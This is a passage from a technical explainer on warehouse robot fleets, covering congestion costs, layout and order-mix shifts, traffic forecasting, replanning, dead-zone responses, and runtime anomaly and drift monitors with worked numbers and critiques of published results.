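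| Situation | Robot-minutes per mission | Missions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No stops | 4.000 | 1,500 |
| 1 stop in 200 missions, no other robots delayed | 4.025 | 1,491 |
| 1 stop in 200 missions, 10 others delayed | 4.275 | 1,404 |
| 3 stops in 200 missions, 10 others delayed | 4.825 | 1,244 |

The stopped robots themselves account for only 9 lost missions an hour. Nearly all of the loss comes from the robots waiting behind them, so a log of only the stopped robots' lost time would understate the total loss about tenfold.

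The last row shows the effect of a layout change that triples the stop rate, perhaps because the robots' map no longer matches the racks. There would be about 19 stops an hour, with an average of 1.6 in progress at any moment. These numbers are invented, and the formula is crude. It overstates the lost time by counting it twice for robots stuck behind two stops at once. But it also assumes that every stop delays exactly 10 robots, although a more crowded floor would probably produce longer queues.

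### Layouts and orders as a source of distribution shift

A new layout can also slow traffic even when no robot stops, because engineers will have chosen the number of robots, the one-way aisles and the storage positions to suit the old layout. A MAPF planner takes the floor graph as an input, so it can plan for the new layout once somebody updates the graph, but updating the graph doesn't change those earlier choices.

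Suppose robots share four cross-aisles equally. Each cross-aisle carries 200 robots an hour, and each robot occupies the crossing for 12 seconds on average, so the crossing is busy for two thirds of the time. If robots arrive at random and their crossing times vary randomly, queueing theory gives an average wait of

wait = 12 seconds × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of time the crossing is busy. With u = 2/3, the wait is 24 seconds. If new racking closes one cross-aisle, the other three each carry 267 robots an hour, u rises to 8/9, and the wait becomes 96 seconds. Traffic in each remaining aisle has risen by a third, but the wait has quadrupled.

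A change in the order mix can have a similar effect. *DEEPFLEET* (2025), the paper on Amazon Robotics' traffic model, notes that on sorting floors, where robots carry single packages to chutes, a spike in demand for certain chutes can cause congestion. On storage floors, the order mix affects how many trips the robots make. For *Robotic warehousing operations*, Barnhart, Jacquillat and Schmid (2024) worked with Amazon Robotics on plans for robots that bring shelves to human pickers. In one of their optimised schedules, a picker took an average of 2.48 items from each shelf, mostly for different orders. At that rate, 1,000 items need about 400 shelf trips. If customers started buying combinations of goods that rarely share a shelf and the average fell to 1.6, those items would need 625 trips.

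The choice of which shelf goes to which workstation also creates traffic, even before routes are planned. Barnhart and colleagues compared two methods for making this choice. Their congestion-aware method estimates how many shelves will pass through each intersection and keeps the number within a limit, while the congestion-blind method ignores these limits. The researchers used both methods to plan simulated 15-minute periods, then ran the plans through a more detailed traffic model that enforced the limits.

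| Warehouse and intersection limits | Blind: items planned | Blind: items achieved | Aware: items planned | Aware: items achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, tight | 189 | 137 | 183 | 182 |
| Small, moderate | 239 | 194 | 222 | 218 |
| Large, tight | 287 | 230 | 258 | 256 |
| Large, moderate | 294 | 243 | 278 | 278 |

The published figures show that congestion-blind assignment plans achieved 10–25% less throughput than congestion-aware plans and fell 17–28% short of their own targets. The paper mistakenly gives the second range as the loss against the congestion-aware solution. In every case, the blind plan had higher planned throughput than the aware plan but lower throughput in traffic. A warehouse whose assignment software uses fixed travel times could run well for months while its aisles are quiet, then lose throughput when a busier season or a new order mix fills them.

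The number of robots that a floor can support also depends on its layout. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated two floors, one modelled on an Amazon warehouse and the other on a Symbotic warehouse. Obstacles cover 15.3% of the first and 56.6% of the second. With prioritised planning in a random order, increasing the fleet from 80 to 120 robots reduced the number of completed tasks from about 2,300 to 1,960 on the Amazon-style floor and from about 1,270 to 720 on the Symbotic-style one. The extra robots obstructed traffic more than they helped, and this effect was much worse on the more cramped floor.

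Zheng and colleagues, a team from MIT and Symbotic, then trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to choose the order. On the Amazon-style floor, the same increase in robots now raised the total from about 2,440 to 2,720 tasks. The network tends to give priority to robots in congested areas, which lets the others get out. These results come from networks trained separately for each floor and fleet size. The researchers also report good performance on floors not used in training, which would be more useful to a company opening a new site, but those tests were also simulations.

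### DeepFleet's forecasts

If software could forecast congestion, it could send robots another way before a jam formed. DeepFleet's developers trained four kinds of model to predict how robots will move, using records from real Amazon storage and sorting floors:

- The *robot-centric* model takes one robot at a time, together with its 30 nearest neighbours and the nearest floor markers and objects. It predicts the robot's next action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting.
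- The *robot-floor* model combines each robot's recent history with a snapshot of the whole floor.
- The *image-floor* model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is one pixel, and predicts the next picture.
- The *graph-floor* model represents the floor as a network of locations and passes information along the links between them.

To test the models, the researchers started each one from a recorded moment and had it predict the next 60 seconds, feeding every prediction back in as the input for the next. They then compared the predicted traffic with what had actually happened. Their main traffic measure starts from the share of travel time that robots lose to one another,

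delay share = (actual travel time − free-flow travel time) / actual travel time,

where free-flow time is how long the trips would take if robots could pass through each other. Congestion delay error is the relative error in this share. If robots really lose 20% of their time, an error of 3.40% means a forecast of about 19.3% or 20.7%.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (metres) | Congestion delay error |
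|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.68 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.11 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.02 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.75 | 14.22% |

A forecast can underestimate delay by at most 100%, so the image-floor model's error of 186.56% must come from predicting far too much congestion. In the example above, it would forecast 57%. The model also made robots jump long distances from one second to the next. A hand-written program carries out the robot-centric model's predicted actions and makes a robot wait if another has already reserved the space ahead. This rule keeps the predicted traffic physically possible and may explain part of the model's advantage. The models also differed greatly in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the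 effect of the designs.

It is unclear whether the results apply to new sites, because the paper describes its test data ambiguously as "7 days across 7 warehouse floors that were held out during training". The training data could have excluded those seven floors entirely, or only those days. If it excluded the floors, an error of 3.40% would be strong evidence that the robot-centric model can forecast traffic in an unfamiliar building. Otherwise, it would show only that the model can forecast another week in a building included in its training data. It is therefore safer to treat the result as evidence about new days only. Each score also covers all seven floors together, so the results do not show how much accuracy a model loses on an unfamiliar layout.

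The robot-centric model may work better on a new floor because it describes everything relative to the robot, so similar crossings give it similar inputs wherever they are in the building. The image-floor model receives absolute floor coordinates, which might tie what it learns to particular places. This reasoning is based only on the models' designs and needs to be tested on floors that are known to be new.

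The test also covers only forecasting, so it does not check Amazon's claim that DeepFleet cuts travel time by 10%. A 60-second forecast also covers only a fifth of a 5-minute stop.

### When to make a new plan

After a delay, the fleet can keep its old plan and wait, or work out a new one. Replanning takes computing time and helps little if the late robot is not in anyone's way. Zahrádka and colleagues therefore calculate slack, which in their method is how long one robot will have to wait for another at a shared cell. If robot A will clear a crossing at 50 seconds and robot B will arrive at 26, the slack is 24 seconds. The software subtracts any waiting already in the original plan, and replans when the largest extra wait in the fleet exceeds a threshold.

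The researchers tested this in 1,300 simulated experiments on four maps, with 5 to 25 robots. In each one, an intruder, such as a maintenance worker, blocked one robot's path for 7 seconds. The researchers ran every case in four ways: without the intruder, with the intruder but no replanning, with the intruder and replanning at a random time, and with the intruder and replanning when the extra wait passed 2 seconds.

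The slack-based method triggered replanning in about a third of the experiments. In those cases, it reduced the intruder's impact on total travel time by 27.37% on average, compared with 7.00% for replanning at a random time. The formula printed in the paper would give the impact that remained, but the other results make sense only if the percentages are reductions. In the other two thirds of the experiments, replanning at a random time made almost no difference, so not replanning was usually the right decision. The averages exclude a few outliers.

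The gain is useful but limited, since almost three quarters of the delay remained even when replanning helped. The search for a new plan usually took well under a second (median 80 milliseconds), but in rare cases it took up to 90 seconds, far longer than the blockage itself. Search times also grow quickly with fleet size, and the largest test had 25 robots, so the results are weak evidence for how replanning would perform in a fleet of hundreds. The simulated robots moved perfectly except for the one blockage, whereas a fleet on a changed floor might have many small delays at once.

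### Dead zones

Some problems, such as a spill or a robot behaving unpredictably, are too serious for traffic to flow around as usual. One response is to stop the whole fleet. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, October 2026) instead proposes closing only the affected area. It defines a dead zone as a rectangle of cells that no robot may leave after the software announces it. In the basic version of the method, robots whose planned paths cross the zone drive into it and stop. In the escape version, they go round its edge anticlockwise and then rejoin their old paths.

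The researchers prove that the escape version causes no collisions if several conditions hold:

- The fleet faces a single dead zone, no larger than a size fixed in advance and away from the edge of the floor.
- Robots move at the same constant speed, do not wait on the escape route and do not replan during the escape.
- In the original plan, any two robots are always at least 2P + 1 cells apart, where P is the number of cells in the ring around the largest allowed zone.

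The spacing rule works because a robot going round the zone is never more than P cells from its planned position at that moment. Two escaping robots can therefore close the gap between them by at most 2P cells, so robots that start 2P + 1 cells apart stay at least one cell apart. A separate timing argument rules out swaps. The detour also changes each robot's arrival time by at most P steps.

This spacing takes up a lot of floor space. A dead zone of one cell has a ring of 8 cells around it, so robots must stay 17 cells apart. For a zone of 3 by 3 cells, the ring has 16 cells and the spacing is 33. The researchers simulated a floor of 50 by 50 cells with up to 15 robots for 1,000 time steps, and averaged the number of finished jobs over 30 runs.

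| Response | Jobs finished, 1 × 1 zone | Jobs finished, 3 × 3 zone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole fleet | about 50 | about 50 |
| Affected robots enter the zone and stop | about 210 | about 210 |
| Escape, with the proven spacing | 74 | 38 |
| Escape, with about half that spacing | 120 | 75 |
| Escape, with about a quarter of that spacing | 160 | 125 |

With the larger zone, the proven escape method allowed only two or three robots onto the floor at a time and finished fewer jobs than the full stop, which Ogorelysheva and colleagues call the worst performer on every measure. The comparison also understates how well a full stop could perform, because the simulated fleet never restarted. Without any stop, the 15 robots would have finished about 225 jobs. The proven method finished 74 with the smaller zone, so a fleet with normal spacing would have to stand still for roughly two thirds of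 the time to finish as few. The wide spacing also reduces throughput on days when nothing goes wrong.

The variants with closer spacing recover much of the lost throughput but have not been proven safe. With 25 robots and a quarter of the spacing proven safe, 3% of runs (one in 30) contained a collision. Half the proven spacing produced no collisions in any test, but a few hundred short simulations cannot rule out rare ones.

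The basic version looks best in the table, and it usually loses only one or two robots per incident. However, by design it sends robots into the area the software has just marked unsafe. That may be acceptable if the problem is a fallen box, but not if it is a person lying on the floor. A site could avoid this by stopping the affected robots before they reach the zone, although they would then block the surrounding aisles.

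The proof also assumes that every robot outside the dead zone moves at constant speed and was on schedule when the alarm came, but real fleets are not that punctual. After a layout change, several robots may already be late or waiting, and some pairs may be closer together than the plan intended. The guarantee then no longer applies, and avoiding a collision depends on each robot's own sensors.

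## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation

Fleet software usually detects a problem only after a robot has stopped or fallen behind schedule. A runtime monitor can raise the alarm earlier by checking the robot's inputs, internal signals or behaviour during operation, as the scan misalignment classifier does for localisation and Fare does for learned steering. A more general monitor turns each image or stretch of sensor data into one number, an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which should rise as conditions become less familiar. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

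### Distance from the training data

Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because a small camera movement changes nearly every pixel. A distance-based monitor instead uses the list of numbers that a trained network computes from an image, called its feature vector. Engineers first run the network on the training images and record the mean feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and which of them vary together. For a new image with features z, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

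D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that is 2 units above the mean on the first feature scores (2 / 2)² = 1, but the same deviation on the second scores (2 / 0.5)² = 16.

A single mean and covariance describe a single cluster of points. If a warehouse has a bright day shift and a dim night shift, its images form two clusters, and the mean lies in the gap between them. A strange image in this gap gets a low anomaly score. Measuring the distance to the nearest of several clusters avoids the problem.

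A detector's score depends on what the network has learned to represent. A network trained to recognise pallets may produce nearly the same features for a dry floor and a wet one. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) points out that much of the research tests detectors on images from a different collection or class, while a robot's real anomalies may differ only subtly from normal images. A good result on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the detector will work in a warehouse. An aisle of rearranged pallets, for example, may look normal but can still mislead the localisation software.

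### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. On familiar inputs the data force the models towards similar answers, while on unfamiliar ones they are freer to differ. If model k gives the answer aₖ and the average of all K answers is ā, the score is the variance

u = (1/K) Σₖ (aₖ − ā)².

For example, five steering models might recommend turning rates of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11 radians per second in an ordinary aisle, a variance of 0.00004. In an unfamiliar loading area, they might recommend −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, a variance of about 0.11.

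*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a way to detect unfamiliar actions proposed for a robot arm by measuring disagreement among several copies of the learned software that rates them. The language model that planned the arm's tasks sometimes proposed impossible actions, such as picking up a table, and the software sometimes rated them highly. The copies disagreed about ten times more on these proposals than on familiar ones, so a fixed threshold could separate the two.

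Models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes where that data has gaps. If none of the training images shows a very low forklift, all five models in an ensemble may classify one as a pallet truck, and the variance between their predictions will be close to zero. The variance can also be high in a harmless situation. When a robot can pass a pillar safely on either side, some models may steer left and others right.

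Running five models also takes more computing power than running one. Monte Carlo dropout reduces the training needed by using a single model, which it runs several times with random parts switched off. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) instead make small random changes to a trained model's weights and compare the original with four altered copies. Only the original controls the robot.

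### Reconstruction and forecast error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it on normal images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar objects badly, and they use the difference between the original and the copy as an anomaly score. Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2021), in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, studied autoencoders on more than 200,000 labelled frames from robots exploring their surroundings. The method struggles to detect anomalies that change few pixels, such as a thin patch of oil on a grey floor. Some autoencoders also rebuild unfamiliar objects quite well, which makes those objects harder to detect.

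A monitor can also use forecasting to check how sensor readings change over time. A model predicts what the sensors should measure next, and the monitor compares the prediction with the actual readings. The model needs the robot's planned commands as an input, because a turn changes the whole camera image even when nothing is wrong. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much the commands help, using a simulated robot that moves around kitchens and handles objects. With a target false-alarm rate of 5% per run, the version with the commands detected 77.9% of disturbances in time to recover, compared with 48.6% for a version that used only the images.

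Two forecasting models can separate known problems from new ones. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) trained one model on videos of a robot reading gauges successfully and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. The system labels a video a success if only the first model forecasts it well, and a known failure if only the second does. If neither does, the system reports an anomaly, which in the tests meant glare, shadow or blur. It correctly classified more than 90% of 135 short test videos from an office and an industrial site.

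A forecast-based monitor can miss an error that unfolds predictably. A robot driving smoothly down the wrong aisle moves just as the model expects.

### How to measure a detector

Researchers report several measures, and a detector can do well on one and badly on another:

- The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of anomalous cases that the detector flags. The *true-negative rate* is the share of normal cases that it leaves alone.
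- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC covers every possible threshold, so it does not show how the detector performs at the one in use.
- The *true-negative rate at 95% true-positive rate* sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of anomalies, and then reports how many normal cases it leaves alone. Finding this threshold requires labelled anomalies, which a new site rarely has.

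The F1 score, used earlier for person detectors, depends on how common anomalies are in the test. Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalies and raises no alarm for 94% of normal cases. If half the test cases are anomalies, 94% of its alarms are correct. If only 1 case in 1,000 is an anomaly, as might happen in a real warehouse, fewer than 2% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

### ODiSAR

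ODiSAR combines forecasting, reconstruction and disagreement in one monitor. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, describe how it works:

1. The input is a recent stretch of the robot's motion data. A transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, forecasts the robot's next positions.
2. A second output of the same network tries to reconstruct the forecast. A large reconstruction error suggests that the forecast is unlike those the network produced in training.
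3. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the forecast several times, and the variance between the repeats measures uncertainty.
4. The software compares both numbers with thresholds based on normal data, set at the mean plus a chosen number of standard deviations, such as three. The reconstruction error decides whether a forecast is normal or anomalous, and the variance decides whether that verdict is confident or uncertain.
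5. For an anomalous forecast, the software lists the measurements that contributed most to the error.

Because ODiSAR compares a forecast with its reconstruction, it does not have to wait for the forecast period to end.

The mobile-robot test took place entirely in simulation, in a model of the robot maker PAL Robotics' office. A TIAGo OMNI Base drove between five points while the software recorded its odometry (the robot's own estimate of its position and motion) ten times a second. After the robot reached the first point, the researchers added random noise to the odometry for 80 seconds, which was the only kind of anomaly in the test.

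| Measure | ODiSAR | Forecast error alone |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 96.52% | 96.56% |
| True-negative rate at 95% true-positive rate | 94.4% | 88.04% |
| F1 for anomalies | 89% | 84% |

The two methods rank the cases equally well, so the more complicated one is better only at particular thresholds. Even at those thresholds, it could raise too many false alarms. In the paper's examples, each forecast covers about 60 readings, which is 6 seconds at this sampling rate. An hour of normal driving would contain 600 such periods, so a true-negative rate of 94.4% would mean about 34 false alarms.

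ODiSAR seems to have used a stricter threshold. It flagged 51.25% of the forecasts, and its F1 scores were 89% for anomalies and 91% for normal driving. If these figures describe the same data, it flagged roughly one normal forecast in six, or about 100 an hour. It also labelled every classification as confident, including the wrong ones, and Isaku and colleagues suggest that the model may be overconfident.

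The test shows that ODiSAR can detect sudden random noise in one simulated building. It doesn't show whether ODiSAR would detect moved racks, which may leave the odometry unchanged, or a worn wheel, which adds a steady error instead of random noise. Isaku and colleagues tried to collect data from a real robot, but found it difficult and possibly unsafe to disturb its sensors on purpose. They suggest testing on sandy or oily floors and around glass.

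### Judgement by a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and written instructions and produces text. It doesn't need a separate list of normal examples, and its broad training might let it recognise hazards that nobody at the site has thought of.

Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested three open models on 34,912 frames from 25 recorded drives, indoors and outdoors. They asked each model to label the current situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73.37%, but 71.6% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have been almost as accurate. No model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames in any configuration.

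The models did better on the middle label, "potentially unsafe". The strongest, Qwen2.5-VL, recognised 30.94% of these frames from 32 images alone, and 50.43% when also given odometry and laser data. A "potentially unsafe" answer could still serve as a warning, so the result for unsafe frames does not rule out a useful monitor.

The test was also harsh because the models had to judge distance from images and guess where the boundary between safe and unsafe lay. Farooq and colleagues labelled the recordings by distance, counting a person closer than 0.6 metres as unsafe in one set, but left the distances out of the instructions to avoid revealing the answers. For the TIAGo recordings, the labels came from the robot's own front laser, so a simple distance rule could have produced them without a language model. A language model would be more useful for a hazard that a laser cannot recognise,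 such as a leaking drum. The three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

Detection speed is another difficulty. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a small robot that sends one image to its models every 5 seconds. At that rate, a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 7.5 metres between images.

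Stored examples can make the answers more accurate. Salvi and Hu (2026), in *Fail-RAG*, combine a vision-language model with retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's instructions:

1. The software arranges frames from a camera in time order within one combined image.
2. An encoder called CLIP turns the combined image into a vector of 512 numbers.
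3. The software searches a database of earlier examples, each stored with a description of what went wrong, for the vectors most similar to the new one.
4. The vision-language model receives the new image, the retrieved examples and an answer template. It marks each part of the operation, such as the arm or the load, as normal, anomalous or unknown, and gives a reason.

Across five operations, Fail-RAG was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the same vision-language model without the database. It did worse in only one setting, a simulation of a robot carrying unstable goods. Three operations used fixed arms for palletising, depalletising and assembly. The other two used a mobile manipulator, an arm on a wheeled base, which Salvi and Hu tested only in simulation. In one of these, small layout changes missing from the map caused collisions, which is similar to the problems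 ordinary transport robots face.

However, the test images showed the same failure scenarios as the database. The result is good evidence that stored examples help a model recognise failures already recorded, but it does not show how the system handles new ones. Salvi and Hu acknowledge that combining frames delays the answer. Their sampling rates imply that each combined image of the mobile manipulator covered about 10 seconds. That is enough to explain a stop afterwards, but the delay is usually too long to prevent a collision.

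### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a known limit on false alarms. Engineers record n normal missions and note the highest score in each one. They then choose a, the largest share of normal missions in which they will tolerate a false alarm, and set the threshold at the k-th smallest of the n scores, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

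and the brackets mean rounding up. In their simulated tests, Lee and Har used 50 successful runs and a = 0.05. This gives 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score.

If a new mission takes place under the same conditions as the first 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible positions when ranked among theirs. Only two of those positions are above the 49th-lowest score, so using that score as the alarm threshold gives a false-alarm probability of at most 2/51, or 3.9%. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution. Setting the threshold at a recorded score requires at least 19 missions to guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, and at least 999 to guarantee at most 0.1%.

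Engineers use one score per mission because consecutive images are nearly identical, so ten thousand frames from a single drive contain much less information about normal variation than the same number from different days.

The guarantee holds only while new missions resemble the calibration missions. For example, if the highest score in each normal mission follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a threshold of 13.3 gives about 5% false alarms. If new lamps raise the mean to 13 without making the robot drive worse, about 44% of missions will trigger a false alarm. Ho and colleagues warn that changes in the environment, the operators' behaviour or the hardware can all make a threshold outdated in this way. The guarantee therefore no longer holds in the conditions the monitor is meant to detect, although a sudden increase in alarms does show that something has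 changed.

Conformal calibration also does not guarantee that a monitor will detect failures. A monitor that produced random numbers instead of using its sensors could be calibrated in the same way. With a = 0.05, it would raise false alarms in at most 5% of normal missions but detect only about 5% of failures. The value of the guarantee depends on how well the underlying score distinguishes normal missions from failures, which engineers have to measure separately with examples of failures.

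### The false-alarm load

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be unworkable when a monitor runs many times a second. A robot that makes 10 checks a second makes 36,000 an hour, so at 0.1% per check it produces

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms per robot-hour.

If each robot checks for unfamiliar conditions 10 times a second and 1 check in 1,000 raises a false alarm, a fleet of 100 robots would produce 3,600 false alarms an hour, or one every second. If each robot also meets one dangerous condition in a 16-hour day and always detects it, only 1 alarm in 577 would be correct. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. To get one false alarm per robot in an 8-hour shift, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 check in 288,000.

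Published methods often have false-positive rates much higher than 0.1%. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) reports a monitor for a language-guided navigation model that detects 44% of departures from the route with a false-positive rate of 10%. The paper describes this rate as low, which may be fair for an experiment, but it would be high for a monitor that checks a working robot several times a second.

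A failure monitor can have a high AUROC and still give frequent warnings when the camera images are unaltered. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of OpenVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, to recognise the moments before a failure. Its AUROC was 97.2% in runs where a black rectangle covered part of the image. When they set a warning threshold and ran the arm with unaltered images, the monitor gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run. They trained and tested the classifier on the same tasks and starting positions, so it could perform worse on new ones.

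### Combining checks over time

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several high scores in a row before raising an alarm. If false high scores were independent and each had a probability of 0.001, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion, and a robot would go for years without a false alarm.

In practice, errors tend to persist, because a reflection that raises one score will probably still be in view a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false high score has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The 36 high scores per hour then come in about 7 clusters with an average length of 5. A cluster reaches a third high score 64% of the time, so the three-in-a-row rule still gives between 4 and 5 false alarms an hour. This is a useful reduction, but the rate is still far higher than one in a billion.

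Waiting also uses up time. The third high score comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres in that time. Farooq and colleagues calculate how early a warning has to come as

required time = reaction time + braking time + safety margin,

where the braking time is the speed divided by the deceleration. For a robot that slows by 1 metre per second every second, braking from 1.5 metres per second takes 1.5 seconds. With half a second each for reaction and margin, the warning must come at least 2.5 seconds before the danger. Farooq and colleagues call a later warning too late, and they also reject warnings that come more than a few seconds before they are needed, since a monitor that warned constantly would otherwise get full marks.

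Averaging recent scores is less abrupt than a three-in-a-row rule. Lee and Har average the last five, so a single spike has little effect but a lasting rise still raises the average. CheckVLA uses a small trained network to detect scores that stay high or keep rising. When Liu and colleagues removed this network and used each score on its own, the share of disturbances detected in time fell from 77.9% to 66.1%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Combining scores had improved detection because the monitor could respond to a series of moderately high scores that were each too weak alone.

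### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

The earlier example of a forklift in a new colour showed that a robot can handle an unfamiliar object safely. Recent studies of robot arms measured how often novelty and failure occur without each other. Lee and Har ran a trained arm through 6,000 simulated trials in 12 sets, in which they moved objects, changed the scene or altered an object's appearance. They tested how well each score distinguished failed trials from successful ones.

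Two of the scores measured novelty in the model's internal features, one by distance to the nearest cluster of familiar examples and the other by random network distillation. For the latter, engineers train one network to imitate another on familiar features, and poor imitation then indicates unfamiliar features. Two more scores measured how much several actions sampled from the unchanged model varied, one as a variance and the other by how widely the resulting paths scattered. The last score came from Lee and Har's own method, which compares altered copies of the model. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

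| Score | Worst set | Best set | Average of 12 sets | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest cluster | 36.2% | 94.8% | 62.5% | 82.2% |
| Random network distillation | 54.2% | 96.8% | 73.6% | 94.8% |
| Variance of sampled actions | 48.4% | 94.8% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Scatter of sampled paths | 42.8% | 95.1% | 84.3% | 71.6% |
| Disagreement between altered copies | 64.0% | 96.1% | 86.6% | 86.2% |

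The novelty scores identified failed trials very well in some sets but were almost useless in others. An AUROC of 36.2% means that successful trials usually received higher novelty scores than failed ones, so an alarm based on them would have been worse than guessing.

The experiment on a real arm gave a different ranking. Lee and Har trained the arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black one, and it failed in 20 of 50 trials. Random network distillation, a pure novelty score, best predicted these failures. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may match failure more closely when a robot has a single, tightly constrained task. If so, novelty scores might suit docking better than general driving, but nobody has tested this on a warehouse robot.

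In a clearer case of harmless novelty, Mahato and Ren changed the colour balance of the images, and the arm failed in none of 100 trials. A monitor that correctly flagged every altered image as unfamiliar would have raised only unnecessary alarms.

Failures can also occur when the model's own uncertainty is low. In one set of simulated CheckVLA runs, the model's uncertainty and the forecast-based risk were both low in a quarter of the failures. In almost half, the model's uncertainty was low but the forecast-based risk was high. A monitor that relied on the model's confidence alone would have missed both groups, nearly three quarters of all failures.

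These results suggest that a warehouse monitor should be judged by how well it predicts failures, such as missed docks and blocked routes. Novelty scores are still useful for choosing which images to label for retraining, because a false alarm there takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time but doesn't stop a robot.

### Slow drift over weeks

Some changes, such as wheel wear and ageing lamps, are too small to trigger an alarm on any single day, and detecting them requires records from many days. They belong to the longest of the three timescales that Sinha and colleagues distinguish, which are real-time decisions, whole tasks, and the cycle in which engineers collect data and retrain models.

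A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up small deviations until they become convincing. Suppose a robot's average docking error is 10 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre from one day to the next. If xₜ is the average error on day t, the test calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − 10) − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S reaches 5. Subtracting 0.5 each day lets ordinary variation cancel out, and the maximum stops a run of good days from building up credit that could hide a later problem.

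If a worn wheel adds 0.1 millimetres a day, and random variation is left out for simplicity, the test develops as follows:

| Day | Average error (mm) | Added to S that day | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 11.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes on day 15, whereas a simple daily limit of 13 millimetres, three standard deviations above normal, would not be reached until day 30. With these settings, a robot with no wear would have a false alarm about once every 900 days if the daily averages are independent and follow a bell curve. A fleet of 100 robots would therefore have one about every nine days, which maintenance staff could reasonably check.

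CUSUM assumes that the average stays constant during normal operation. According to *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026), the test raises excessive false alarms each time a robot switches between different kinds of movement. Engineers can reduce this problem by comparing measurements taken under the same conditions, for example by recording the docking error only at one station and with an empty cart.

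Regular recalibration can hide drift. If engineers reset the normal average every week from the previous week's data, the baseline shifts as the wheel wears, and S may never reach 5. Keeping the average from the day the robot entered service avoids this, but engineers then need to record every repair and layout change that legitimately altered the average.

### Comparing robots across a fleet

A single robot's data often cannot show whether the robot or the building has changed. If its docking error grows, the cause could be a worn wheel, a station knocked out of place or an outdated map. Data from other robots that use the same stations can help distinguish these causes.

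| Where the error grows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One robot, at every station | Wear or damage on that robot |
| Every robot, at one station | A moved station or an outdated part of the map |
| Every robot, at every station, from the same date | A software update or a change across the site |

Fleet data also make small shared changes visible sooner. An increase of 0.3 millimetres is hard to see in one robot whose daily average has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. If 100 robots vary independently, the standard deviation of their combined average is only 0.1 millimetres, so the same increase is three standard deviations and can be detected within a day. Similarly, one robot that raises an alarm at the same dock door once a week may attract no attention, but 100 such robots will raise about 14 alarms a day there.

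*A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines* (2019) describes software that groups machines working under similar conditions and gives each an anomaly score based on how far it differs from its group. The software can wait for several consecutive periods before it reports a fault. It needs no training data because the other machines serve as the reference, so it would suit a new warehouse with no history. The grouping matters because a robot that carries heavy loads over a rough dock floor will differ from one that carries empty crates, even when both are in good condition.

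However, comparing robots only with one another misses changes that affect the whole fleet. When new lamps affect every camera in the building equally, no robot differs from its group, and all the anomaly scores stay low. As well as comparing each robot with its neighbours, a monitoring system therefore needs to compare the whole fleet with its own earlier records, which would reveal the change.

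## Slowing, stopping and recovering after an alarm

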